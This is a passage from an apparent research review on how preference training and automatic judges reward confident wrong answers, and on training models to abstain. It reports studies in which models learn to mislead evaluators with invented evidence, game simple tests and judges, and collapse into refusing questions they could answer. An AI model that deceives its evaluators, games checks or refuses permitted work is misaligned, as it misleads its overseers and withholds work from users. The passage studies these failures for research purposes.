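Here $a$ is the answer and $e$ is whatever follows it. Both replies begin with "A new moon", so $\log \pi(a \mid x)$ cancels and the loss depends only on $e$. Training on this pair makes the defence more probable but doesn't directly make the answer less probable.

A reward model can have the same effect in group-relative training. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but the reward model gives 0.50 to seven of them and 0.52 to the one with a neat explanation. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this gap, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.6, the same as a single correct answer would get under a binary reward.

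### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors more convincing to people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the older form of preference training and uses a reward model.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens. The model, based on Llama 2 7B, had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. They trained it with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained to imitate people's judgments of such arguments, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The second task was to write programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. The reward was 1 if a program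 passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then asked people to judge output from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators for QuALITY had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for a correct judgment than for a wrong one.

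| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. QuALITY questions had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore came from better arguments for those wrong answers.

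The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, and in each experiment at least 71% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training than before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In one case after training, it backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs became harder to read but better at passing simple tests. One passed all four tests its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests.

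As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, rewarding them only for choosing the right option on QuALITY and for passing every test in programming. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than before. The explanations on QuALITY were generally unconvincing because this reward did nothing to improve them. They left evaluators unsure, which is still better than confidently accepting a wrong answer.

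### Stories cut short

The QuALITY experiment had serious flaws. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward models were never given the story, while the model being trained was given only the story's first few hundred tokens. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their reruns, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

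They then gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended partly on the older setup. In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

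Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model, which produced the 65.1% figure. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They report that the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, since people often judge answers without checking a long source.

The critique weakens the study as evidence about preference training in general, because training made the model more accurate when it could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. The flaws meant that neither was possible, which is roughly the situation when a model reliably gets a question wrong and the judge doesn't know the answer. The study is therefore more relevant to the moon question than to ordinary training, although a model with a missing story has to guess, and the moon error isn't a guess.

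### Judges that are also language models

A newer experiment replaces people with an automatic judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to favor answers the judge had accepted over those it had rejected. A required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning and kept its accuracy low. After two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

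The gap between approval and accuracy follows from a simple identity. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{approval} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - am$$

The gap cannot exceed $1-a$, so an accurate model has little room to exploit the judge. When Zhou let the model reason normally, it got 84% of a related set of problems right before training, and the gap after training was 9 points. On a question the model reliably gets wrong, $a$ is close to zero, so the gap is close to $f$. In the main experiment, training raised $f$ from 65% to 91%.

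Judges that had played no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, accepted 76% of them before training and 92% after. Even when three judges from different companies had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap hardly changed. With Gemma as both model and judge, the effect appeared in only three of five runs.

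The most effective fix was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer still left it accepting 72% of the wrong answers, but committing to an answer first cut this to 1%. The judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so it had the ability to catch the errors all along. Zhou shows that if the judge's answer is independent of the model's,

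$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the problems the model got wrong.

This doesn't help on the moon question if the judge is the same model. The judge would commit to "a new moon" and then approve the response because the answers match. The judge has to be a model that doesn't share the error.

### What spreads beyond the rewarded question

Rewarding one wrong answer about the moon would matter more if it also made the model's other answers worse. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined whether this happens in 814 training runs with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered short factual questions or said "I don't know", and various judges supplied the reward.

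Rewarding wrong answers mostly affected how the model answered those same questions. In one test, an artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers by a fixed rule unrelated to their content. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, so the model had learned which errors earned a reward. On new questions, it accepted 35–36% of wrong answers, no more than expected by chance.

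The form of an answer did spread to new questions. When a grader favored long answers, the model answered new questions at greater length in all eight runs. This suggests that rewarding a defence of "a new moon" would reinforce that error and also teach the model to argue at length elsewhere, though Yue and Vance didn't test persuasive arguments directly. Longer answers can also be more accurate. One judge led Llama 3.1 8B to answer a set of Google queries in full sentences, and the model then correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong.

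A judge's doubts about a whole kind of question spread too, and could make a model refuse questions it had answered correctly before training.

### When the majority answer serves as the key

Trainers can do without a judge by treating the model's most common answer as correct. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers a question many times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.

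Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at the moon question say "a new moon" and one says "a full moon". The average reward is 15/16, or 0.9375, and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1-0.9375}{0.242} \approx +0.26, \qquad A_{\text{full}} = \frac{0-0.9375}{0.242} \approx -3.87$$

With an answer key, the advantages would be the same size but have opposite signs. The lucky right answer would then be the most useful attempt in the group, but majority voting penalises it most heavily. If all 16 attempts say "a new moon", every advantage is zero and training leaves the error unchanged.

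Drawing more samples doesn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a question with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability $\rho$ below one half, the chance that a majority of $n$ samples is wrong is at least

$$1 - e^{-2n(1/2-\rho)^2}$$

At $\rho = 1/16$ this is 99.7% for 15 samples and over 99.999% for 31. By the same reasoning, voting favors the right answer when $\rho$ is above one half, so it tends to strengthen whichever answer the model already gives most often. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that without outside help, a confident wrong majority generally looks just like a confident right one.

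The rewards are more accurate when the wrong answers vary. Suppose all 16 guesses at an obscure birthday are wrong and only two agree. The shared date becomes the label, and the other 14 guesses correctly get a reward of 0. *TRUER* (2026) calls it a "lucky hit" when most of the rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. In the moon example, all 16 rewards are wrong.

But the two matching dates each get an advantage of +2.6, which makes that date more likely to win the next vote. If this happens often enough, a model that gave varying wrong dates could start giving the same wrong date consistently. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority-vote training as a race between the leading answers, where chance affects which one wins.

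Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the method still raised Qwen3-4B's score on the MATH-500 test from 53% to 89%. They then tracked individual problems in three models on two mathematics tests and found that most of the improvement came from problems the models could already solve. The models answered about 45% of the problems correctly from start to finish, and became more consistent on them. Only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved, while 21.6% were solvable at the start and got worse.

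Training did the most damage to the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. On MATH-500, it got worse on 54% of problems and newly learned 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and newly learned 0.4%. Llama's average score still rose from 44% to 52%, so the damage didn't show in the average. On the problems where Llama got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third.

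*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong more often on harder questions, which makes them more dangerous to train on. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes models that improved at first, then collapsed as they learned to exploit labels they had generated.

Lin and colleagues reduced the damage with three changes. They lowered the reward while a problem's majority answer kept changing, gave a small reward to popular minority answers, and often skipped problems on which one answer had come to dominate after competing with others. The share of Llama's problems that got worse fell from 60% to 28%. These changes wouldn't help with the moon question, because a minority answer needs about a quarter of the votes to earn the small reward and "a full moon" has one in 16. Lin and colleagues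 say there is little to save when a model's accuracy starts near zero.

Yue and Vance avoid the feedback loop by taking the vote once, before training. They reward the model for giving the answer that most of its untrained samples agree on, and for abstaining when the samples disagree. Averaged over six combinations of model and data set, this method scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key, without using any labels. On the moon question, though, the samples agree, so this method would reward the model for saying "a new moon".

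### The penalty for sounding unsure

A model could at least admit some doubt, as in "I think it's a new moon, but I'm not certain." Preference training tends to discourage this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored different phrasings of an answer. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86.

The same paper found a similar bias in the human judgments used to train reward models. Raters didn't favor expressions of certainty, but they did mark down expressions of doubt. Training on these judgments therefore rewards a model for leaving out "I'm not sure", but not for adding "I'm certain". A general penalty on hedging discourages justified hedges along with unjustified ones.

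*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested preferred replies that gave high numerical confidence scores, though some much more than others. Ordinary preference training may therefore undo some of the benefit of earlier training with calibration rewards. Newer reward models may be less biased.

However, raters don't object to all vagueness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of replies got the top rating from an evaluator, a 48% increase. On a set of questions about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words (qualifiers that make a claim vague) and true but misleading statements. A reply can therefore avoid committing to a claim and still get a high rating, even though "I'm not sure" would probably lower its score.

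### Learning from two wrong answers

Pairs of wrong answers can be useful if the judge picks the one closer to the truth. On the moon question, "a gibbous moon", which is more than half lit, is closer to a full moon than "a new moon" is. Preferring it would move the model toward the correct answer.

In *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), Yao, Ding and colleagues tried this on four tasks: fill-in-the-blank knowledge questions, biographies, commonsense questions and finding the shortest path through a network. They collected several answers to each question, threw away the correct ones and had a language model rank the rest. Then they trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs of these ranked wrong answers.

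The measures of closeness included the number of correctly filled blanks and the length of a path. If the shortest path has length 4, for example, an answer of 5 is less wrong than an answer of 6. The best judge, GPT-4o, picked the less wrong answer in 71% of the pairs where its scores differed most. It did markedly worse on its own answers. Always choosing the longer answer was right slightly less than half the time, so a judge that favored detail would have done no better than chance.

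Training only on pairs of wrong answers raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average and lowered calibration error by 0.044. Accuracy rose most on the shortest-path task, from 14% to as much as 30%. Training on pairs with one right answer raised accuracy more overall, by up to 13.4 points on average over three tasks, but reached only 27% on the shortest-path task. Training on a mixture of both kinds of pair gave the best calibration.

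This shows that a judge's ranking of wrong answers can reflect more than style. But the model could already solve many of these problems, since Yao and colleagues had deliberately removed its correct answers. Accuracy on two related but unseen tasks rose by only 0.2 points. The method also works only if the wrong answers differ. If the model answers "a new moon" every time, no answer is less wrong than another, and the judge can rank only the explanations.

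A trainer who has the answer key could rank wrong answers by how much doubt they express, placing "A new moon, but I'm not sure" above "Definitely a new moon". That would reverse the raters' usual preference for confident answers, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this ranking.

### What each remedy leaves unrewarded

A trainer can stop rewarding persuasive errors by changing what earns the reward. Each option removes a different part of the reply from the score:

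| Training rewards | It leaves unrewarded | What can still earn the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | The explanation, and any expression of doubt | A right answer reached by bad reasoning |
| Steps that pass a check | A persuasive argument with a detectable flaw | A false step that the checker also believes |
| An honest report after the answer | Covering up a known fault | A sincere report that a wrong answer is right |

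**Scoring only the answer** is the safest way to avoid training a model to persuade, as control experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Zhou suggest. This method requires an answer key and a model that is right at least occasionally, so that there is something to reward. Zhou tried replacing the key with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same. Removing the reward for persuasion stops errors from becoming more convincing, but it doesn't necessarily correct them.

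The explanation also gets no credit of its own, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last line scores the same as a wrong guess.

**Checking the steps** would give credit for such work. It could also catch the faulty defence of "a new moon", which starts from the true statement that the earth is in the middle and then wrongly concludes that the moon's sunlit side faces away from us. A checker can reject that step, however well written the rest is, but only if they know the geometry. Someone with the same misconception will accept the step and reward the whole argument.

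Software can help when a step is a calculation, but many steps in ordinary explanations aren't. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses outside tools to check a model's attempts and gives the verified ones more weight in the vote. Another method, CoVo, needs no outside check. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, it measures how consistently the stages of an argument support its conclusion, and its developers report more stable training than with majority voting. But Wen and colleagues found that consistency was one of the things that made wrong arguments more convincing, so CoVo could give a very high score to a smooth defence of "a new moon".

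An opponent who looks for flaws in the answer may be more useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of 20 test conditions, at least 70% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. Judges who heard only one side tended to accept a plausible story. Debate also gives them an argument against the answer, but an opponent who shares the misconception may find nothing to object to.

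**Rewarding a separate honest report** adds a second reward without changing the one for the answer. OpenAI researchers used this method to train models to write "confessions". *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) explains that the model reports on itself after its main answer, and that the reward for honesty doesn't depend on that answer. The model therefore gains nothing by defending a bad answer in its confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions rarely missed misbehavior.

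*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a related method that uses factual questions. One training example has a question about what to call the death of cells through injury or disease. One version gives the right answer, "necrosis", and another gives a wrong one, "apoptosis". A follow-up question is whether the answer was true, and the model learns to answer yes in the first version and to admit the error in the second. *Split Personality Training* reports that models trained this way also admitted to hidden objectives, which the training examples hadn't covered.

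Training a model to give these reports could in theory make its ordinary answers worse, because it changes the same weights that produce those answers. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model writes its main answer.

None of these methods solves the problem with the moon question. The examples in *Spilling the Beans* use questions the model can answer, so the model has the knowledge to recognise the planted error. A model that always says "a new moon" may lack that knowledge, in which case it can honestly say yes when asked whether its answer was true.

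## Can abstention be trained without losing correct answers?

A model that can tell which questions it gets wrong must still learn to abstain on them, and training it to do so can also make it abstain on questions it would have answered correctly. Critics say this makes models refuse far too often. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, conclude that trainers should not give models the option to abstain during training. Defenders of abstention training agree that models can end up refusing too often, but blame the optimisation. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, changed the optimisation and lost few correct answers.

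A model that abstains as intended will lose some correct answers. Suppose it gets each of ten questions right 40% of the time. If it should answer only when it has at least a 50% chance of being right, it should decline all ten, which on average removes six errors and four correct answers. Refusal is excessive only when the model declines questions it would get right more often than the threshold requires. A fall in correct answers is therefore weak evidence of excessive refusal unless someone also checks which questions the model declined.

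### When the model never says "I don't know"

A three-way reward can't teach abstention to a model that never abstains. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues ran into this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) with Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model. They told it to answer competition mathematics problems only if it was certain, and it declined 0.03% of them. They then trained it with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −0.25 for abstaining. Accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but the model still never abstained. In another run, they first fine-tuned the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it declined 39% of the problems but solved only 35%.

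A binary reward can also remove abstentions that a model used to make. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B first with a binary reward and then with a reward for abstaining. By the second stage the model had stopped abstaining, so there were no abstentions to reward, and it still made none at the end of training.

### When the model stops answering

The opposite failure is a model that abstains on everything. Arora and colleagues give a success a score of 1, an abstention $c$ and an error 0, so training favours abstention wherever the model's success rate is below $c$. This is the correct policy for a model whose abilities are fixed, but a model in training is supposed to improve, and early on its success rate may be below $c$ on nearly every question.

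If it responds by abstaining everywhere, it can hardly recover. A model that abstains 99.9% of the time produces groups of eight identical abstentions 99.2% of the time, and identical scores carry no signal. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one outcome, such as abstaining, has probability $p_o$, the size of the average update is at most

$$K\,(1-p_o)$$

where $K$ is a constant. The update therefore shrinks to nothing as $p_o$ approaches 1, even if the model is stuck on a bad outcome.

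They demonstrated the collapse in a maze. A small network could succeed by walking to a goal, which was always reachable within the 50-step limit, or abstain by taking an open passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With $c = 0.4$, the network trained with GRPO went to the safe square every time after a few updates. So did one trained with RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

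Adjusting the reward $c$ helped only within a narrow range. With RLOO and $c = 0.1$, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. Every tested value from 0.3 upwards made it stop pursuing the goal.

One possible remedy is to keep the reward for abstaining just below the model's current success rate. When Arora and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, abstentions rose to about 30% and then suddenly fell below 0.5%, so the model ended up answering almost every question.

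### How hard questions silence easy ones

The maze network gave up before it had learned the task. Che and colleagues found a worse failure, in which a model stopped answering questions it could already answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of short factual questions that it usually got right and ones it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first word had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so they could measure the exact probability of each.

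They then checked 500 other questions of the kind the model usually got right. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering one of these fell from 100% to under 1%. When they made the model answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. This happened in all three runs. In a control experiment that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. So the reward signal on the hard questions had caused the refusals on easy ones.

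The usual penalty for drifting from the original model might seem likely to pull the answers back. To see why it doesn't, let $v$ be the number the network computes when it decides whether to answer, and $\sigma(v)$ the resulting probability of answering. Any change in $v$ affects both the reward and the drift penalty through the same factor,

$$\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

If the model answers one question in 100,000, this factor is about 0.00001, and both forces almost vanish. Che and colleagues measured both forces in the collapsed model and found them at or extremely close to zero.

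The failure is easy to miss because the average reward improves. It starts below zero, rises as the model gives fewer wrong answers, and levels off at zero when the model stops answering. The model can recover, but slowly. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model answered almost no questions for about 6,000 updates before it began to answer again.

According to Che and colleagues, this collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average. That condition helps explain why studies of the same three-way reward (+1, 0 and −1) disagree. In the table, the starting score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones before training, in points.

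| Model and questions | Starting score | Correct, before and after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | +38 | 65% → 56% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions with web pages (Wei and colleagues) | +5 | 49% → 57% | 24% |
| Granite 2B, medical exams (Jha and colleagues) | −4 | 45% → 15% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Google queries (Gao and colleagues) | −17 | 39% → 35% | 54% |
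| Qwen2.5 7B, Google queries (Gao and colleagues) | −22 | 23% → 12% | 83% |

The three models that started below zero abstained on more than half of the questions, and the two that started above zero didn't. Five runs on different questions can't establish a rule, and Jha and colleagues tested their trained models on only about 100 questions. But the pattern suggests that Wei and colleagues got good results with this reward partly because they started with a model that was right more often than wrong.

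This is awkward for anyone who wants to teach abstention on reliably wrong questions, because those questions lower the average score. Suppose a model gets 90% of ordinary questions right and loses 3 points for each wrong answer. If reliably wrong questions make up more than a sixth of the training data, answering everything loses points on average. With a penalty of 1 point, that threshold rises to 44%.

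Group-relative training causes a further problem at high penalties. Once the model rarely answers, a group of eight responses usually contains at most one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives that answer an advantage of about +2.6 if right and −2.6 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns to answer questions it gets right more than half the time, even if the trainer set the threshold at 90%.

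### Changing what an abstention earns

Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, an abstention always earns more than the group's average reward, and early in training these groups outnumber the others that affect how often a model abstains. Chance also plays a part. With the ordinary three-way reward and batches of 64, Llama 3.1 8B soon abstained on everything, while with larger batches its accuracy fell less sharply. The reward was the same in each case, which supports the defenders.

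Their method, KARL, decides what an abstention earns by looking at the model's other attempts:

- If any of the eight attempts is correct, a correct answer earns +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
- If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1.

In the first half of training, half of the questions use a plain binary reward instead, so the model practises answering before it learns to abstain.

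This rule works well for questions the model reliably gets wrong. If a model is right once in a thousand tries, more than 99% of groups contain no correct answer, and abstaining in those groups earns the full reward. But the rule is lenient towards guessing. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, 57% of groups contain at least one correct answer, and in those groups KARL punishes abstention as severely as an error.

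The results for Llama 3.1 8B on Google queries show how this leniency affects the score. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 1 point or 3.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −127 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
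| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL raised accuracy by 4 points over the untrained model while greatly reducing errors. Compared with a binary reward, however, KARL reduced correct answers by 13.6 points and wrong answers by 27 points. It recovers some of the correct answers that the three-way reward loses, but it also makes more errors, and it scores lower than the three-way reward at a penalty of 3. For Qwen2.5 7B, it scores lower even at a penalty of 1.

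Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, make a smaller change. They keep the three-way reward, calculate the usual advantages, and then add

$$1 - 2\hat{p}$$

to the advantage of each abstention, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct answers among the attempts that gave one. If one of six answers is right, each abstention gains 0.67, and if five of six are right, it loses 0.67. They adjust the advantage instead of the reward because a higher reward for abstaining would also raise the group's average, which would weaken the signal from a rare correct answer.

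They compared TIAR with the plain three-way reward on *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of question sets that tests whether models decline questions with no definite answer as posed. TIAR did better on 17 of the 31 sets, but each result comes from a single training run. A version with 0.3 times the adjustment did worse than both the full adjustment and none, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. TIAR also doesn't fix the cause of the collapse. When every answer in a group is wrong, it pushes the model even harder towards abstaining.

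### GracefulRL

Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with a different objective for each question:

$$J = (1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\big(1 - P(\text{error})\big)$$

Success raises both terms, abstention raises only the second, and an error raises neither. The logarithms prevent the collapse because going from a success rate of 0.1% to 0.2% improves the first term as much as going from 10% to 20%. Training therefore still strongly rewards correct answers from a model that almost always abstains.

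In training, the model makes several attempts at a question. If $N_S$ of them succeed and $N_F$ are abstentions, the weights are

$$a_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-c}{N_S} + \frac{c}{N_S+N_F}, \qquad a_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{c}{N_S+N_F}, \qquad a_{\text{error}} = 0$$

and the advantage of an attempt is its weight minus the group's average. (The algorithm also adds a small constant to the denominators, which these examples leave out.)

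Suppose a model attempts the moon question eight times with $c = 0.4$, abstaining once and answering "a new moon" seven times. The abstention has a weight of 0.4 and each error has a weight of 0, so the average is 0.05. The abstention gets an advantage of +0.35 and each error gets −0.05. An ordinary three-way reward would give the same advantages if the trainer subtracted the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

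The methods differ once a correct answer appears. With one success, three abstentions and four errors, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Three-way reward | GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.725 | +0.575 |
| Abstention | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Wrong answer | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The three-way reward trains the model to abstain more on a question it has just solved, but GracefulRL removes that incentive if the model answers the question correctly even once.

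This persistence also keeps the model answering questions it can't learn to answer correctly. If its answers are right with a fixed probability $p$ below $c$, the objective is highest when it answers $(1-c)/(1-p)$ of the time. When $p$ is near zero, that is about 60% of the time at $c = 0.4$ and 20% at $c = 0.8$. Real training should lead to fewer answers than this, because the language-model runs used 32 attempts per question. At a success rate of one in a thousand, 97% of these groups of 32 contain no correct answer and so only reinforce abstaining.

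Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to work at five levels of caution. Each problem ended with a sentence that specified the level, from "always attempt an answer" at $c = 0$ to "avoid guessing" at $c = 0.8$. On the AIME competitions from 2024 to 2026, moving from the least to the most cautious level cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 points. This improves on the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on varying penalties, whose behavior barely changed with the penalty.

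Even at the most cautious setting, the model answers too often. If 79.1% of attempts were wrong at the boldest setting, at most 20.9% were right, so at most 17.8% were right at the most cautious one. At $c = 0.8$, the model should answer only if an error is less than 20% likely, but at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. It would have earned a higher reward on these very hard problems by abstaining every time.

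The method also worked when a model had to make a series of moves. In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares and loses by hitting a mine. Playing it safe until the turns ran out counted as abstaining. With no reward for playing safe, a trained model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a reward of $c = 0.5$ for playing safe, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept the model in positions that were easier to win from. With the same reward, training with RLOO collapsed, and the model neither won a game nor hit a mine.

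The model's written reasoning suggests what triggers an abstention. In a problem about marbles in an urn, the model calculated that the product of two whole numbers had to be 5/3, wrote that this was impossible, failed to find the mistake, and answered "I don't know". Other abstentions came after the model failed to find any workable approach. The moon question produces neither a contradiction nor difficulty finding an approach, so success on AIME doesn't show that GracefulRL would help there.

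### Abstain in training or only afterwards?

Che and colleagues propose the opposite repair. The model has to answer every question in training and report a confidence, and a program applies the threshold after training is over. Since the model can't abstain, it can't get stuck abstaining. The reward is RLCR's with more weight on being right:

$$R = \alpha z + 1 - (z-q)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the reported confidence. A right answer then earns

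$$\alpha - 1 + 2q$$

more than a wrong one. RLCR corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, which is why a lucky "full moon" at 3% confidence gained only 0.06. With $\alpha = 2$ it gains 1.06, so the model can admit that it is almost certainly wrong and still have a good reason to look for the right answer.

They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with $\alpha = 2$, on the same mixture of questions that had made it stop answering before. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. However, a small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence written out by the model would work equally well.

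Arora and colleagues tested the same general approach by training models with ordinary RLCR and showing an answer only if its stated confidence reached a cut-off, which they varied. GracefulRL gave more correct answers than this method at a given error rate for both model sizes they tried, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The RLCR models had two problems that better training might have fixed. The larger model became less accurate after about 400 updates, even as its Brier score kept improving. A larger $\alpha$ might address this. The smaller model ended up using only three confidence values, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves few cut-offs to choose from. The supervised preparation that Wang and colleagues recommend addresses this problem. Nobody has yet compared GracefulRL with a version of RLCR that includes these changes, so it is still unclear whether a model should learn to abstain or only to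 report its confidence.

### What ordinary reasoning training does to abstention

Much reinforcement learning doesn't reward abstention. Models rewarded only for correct answers can lose more than 80% of their refusals on unanswerable questions, a loss Shi and colleagues call the "hallucination tax." Adding 10% unanswerable problems to the training data restored most of those refusals.

For broader evidence, Kirichenko and colleagues built *AbstentionBench* from 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary information, as when an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't mention its weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after a model's training. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the background and keeping only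 the final question.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average than the ordinary chat models they came from. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on most. They often invented information missing from the questions. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which suggests that some of the models detected the problem and answered anyway.

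Models saved at successive stages of Tülu 3's training show that supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then reduced it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Within the Llama family, model size made almost no difference to abstention.

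The problem persists in newer models. Pan and colleagues ran part of the benchmark on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, three commercial models from late 2025. The models declined between 62% and 68% of the mathematics problems they should have declined because information was missing, and they hardly ever declined an answerable one.

Training with GracefulRL seems to reverse some of the damage. Arora and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but its abstention score across the whole benchmark rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. The score is F1, which falls when a model answers unanswerable questions or declines answerable ones. A standard chat model of the same size scored 0.59.

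These tests mostly use questions that nobody could answer as written, which may be easier to recognise than questions the model reliably gets wrong. Arora and colleagues point out that *AbstentionBench* labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so declining an answerable question counts as a mistake even if the model would have got it wrong.

### How much refusal is excessive?

Che and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of excessive refusal. When they made the model answer the questions it had declined, it answered nearly all of them correctly. However, they designed their training mixture to cause excessive refusal, so their result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't indicate how common it is.

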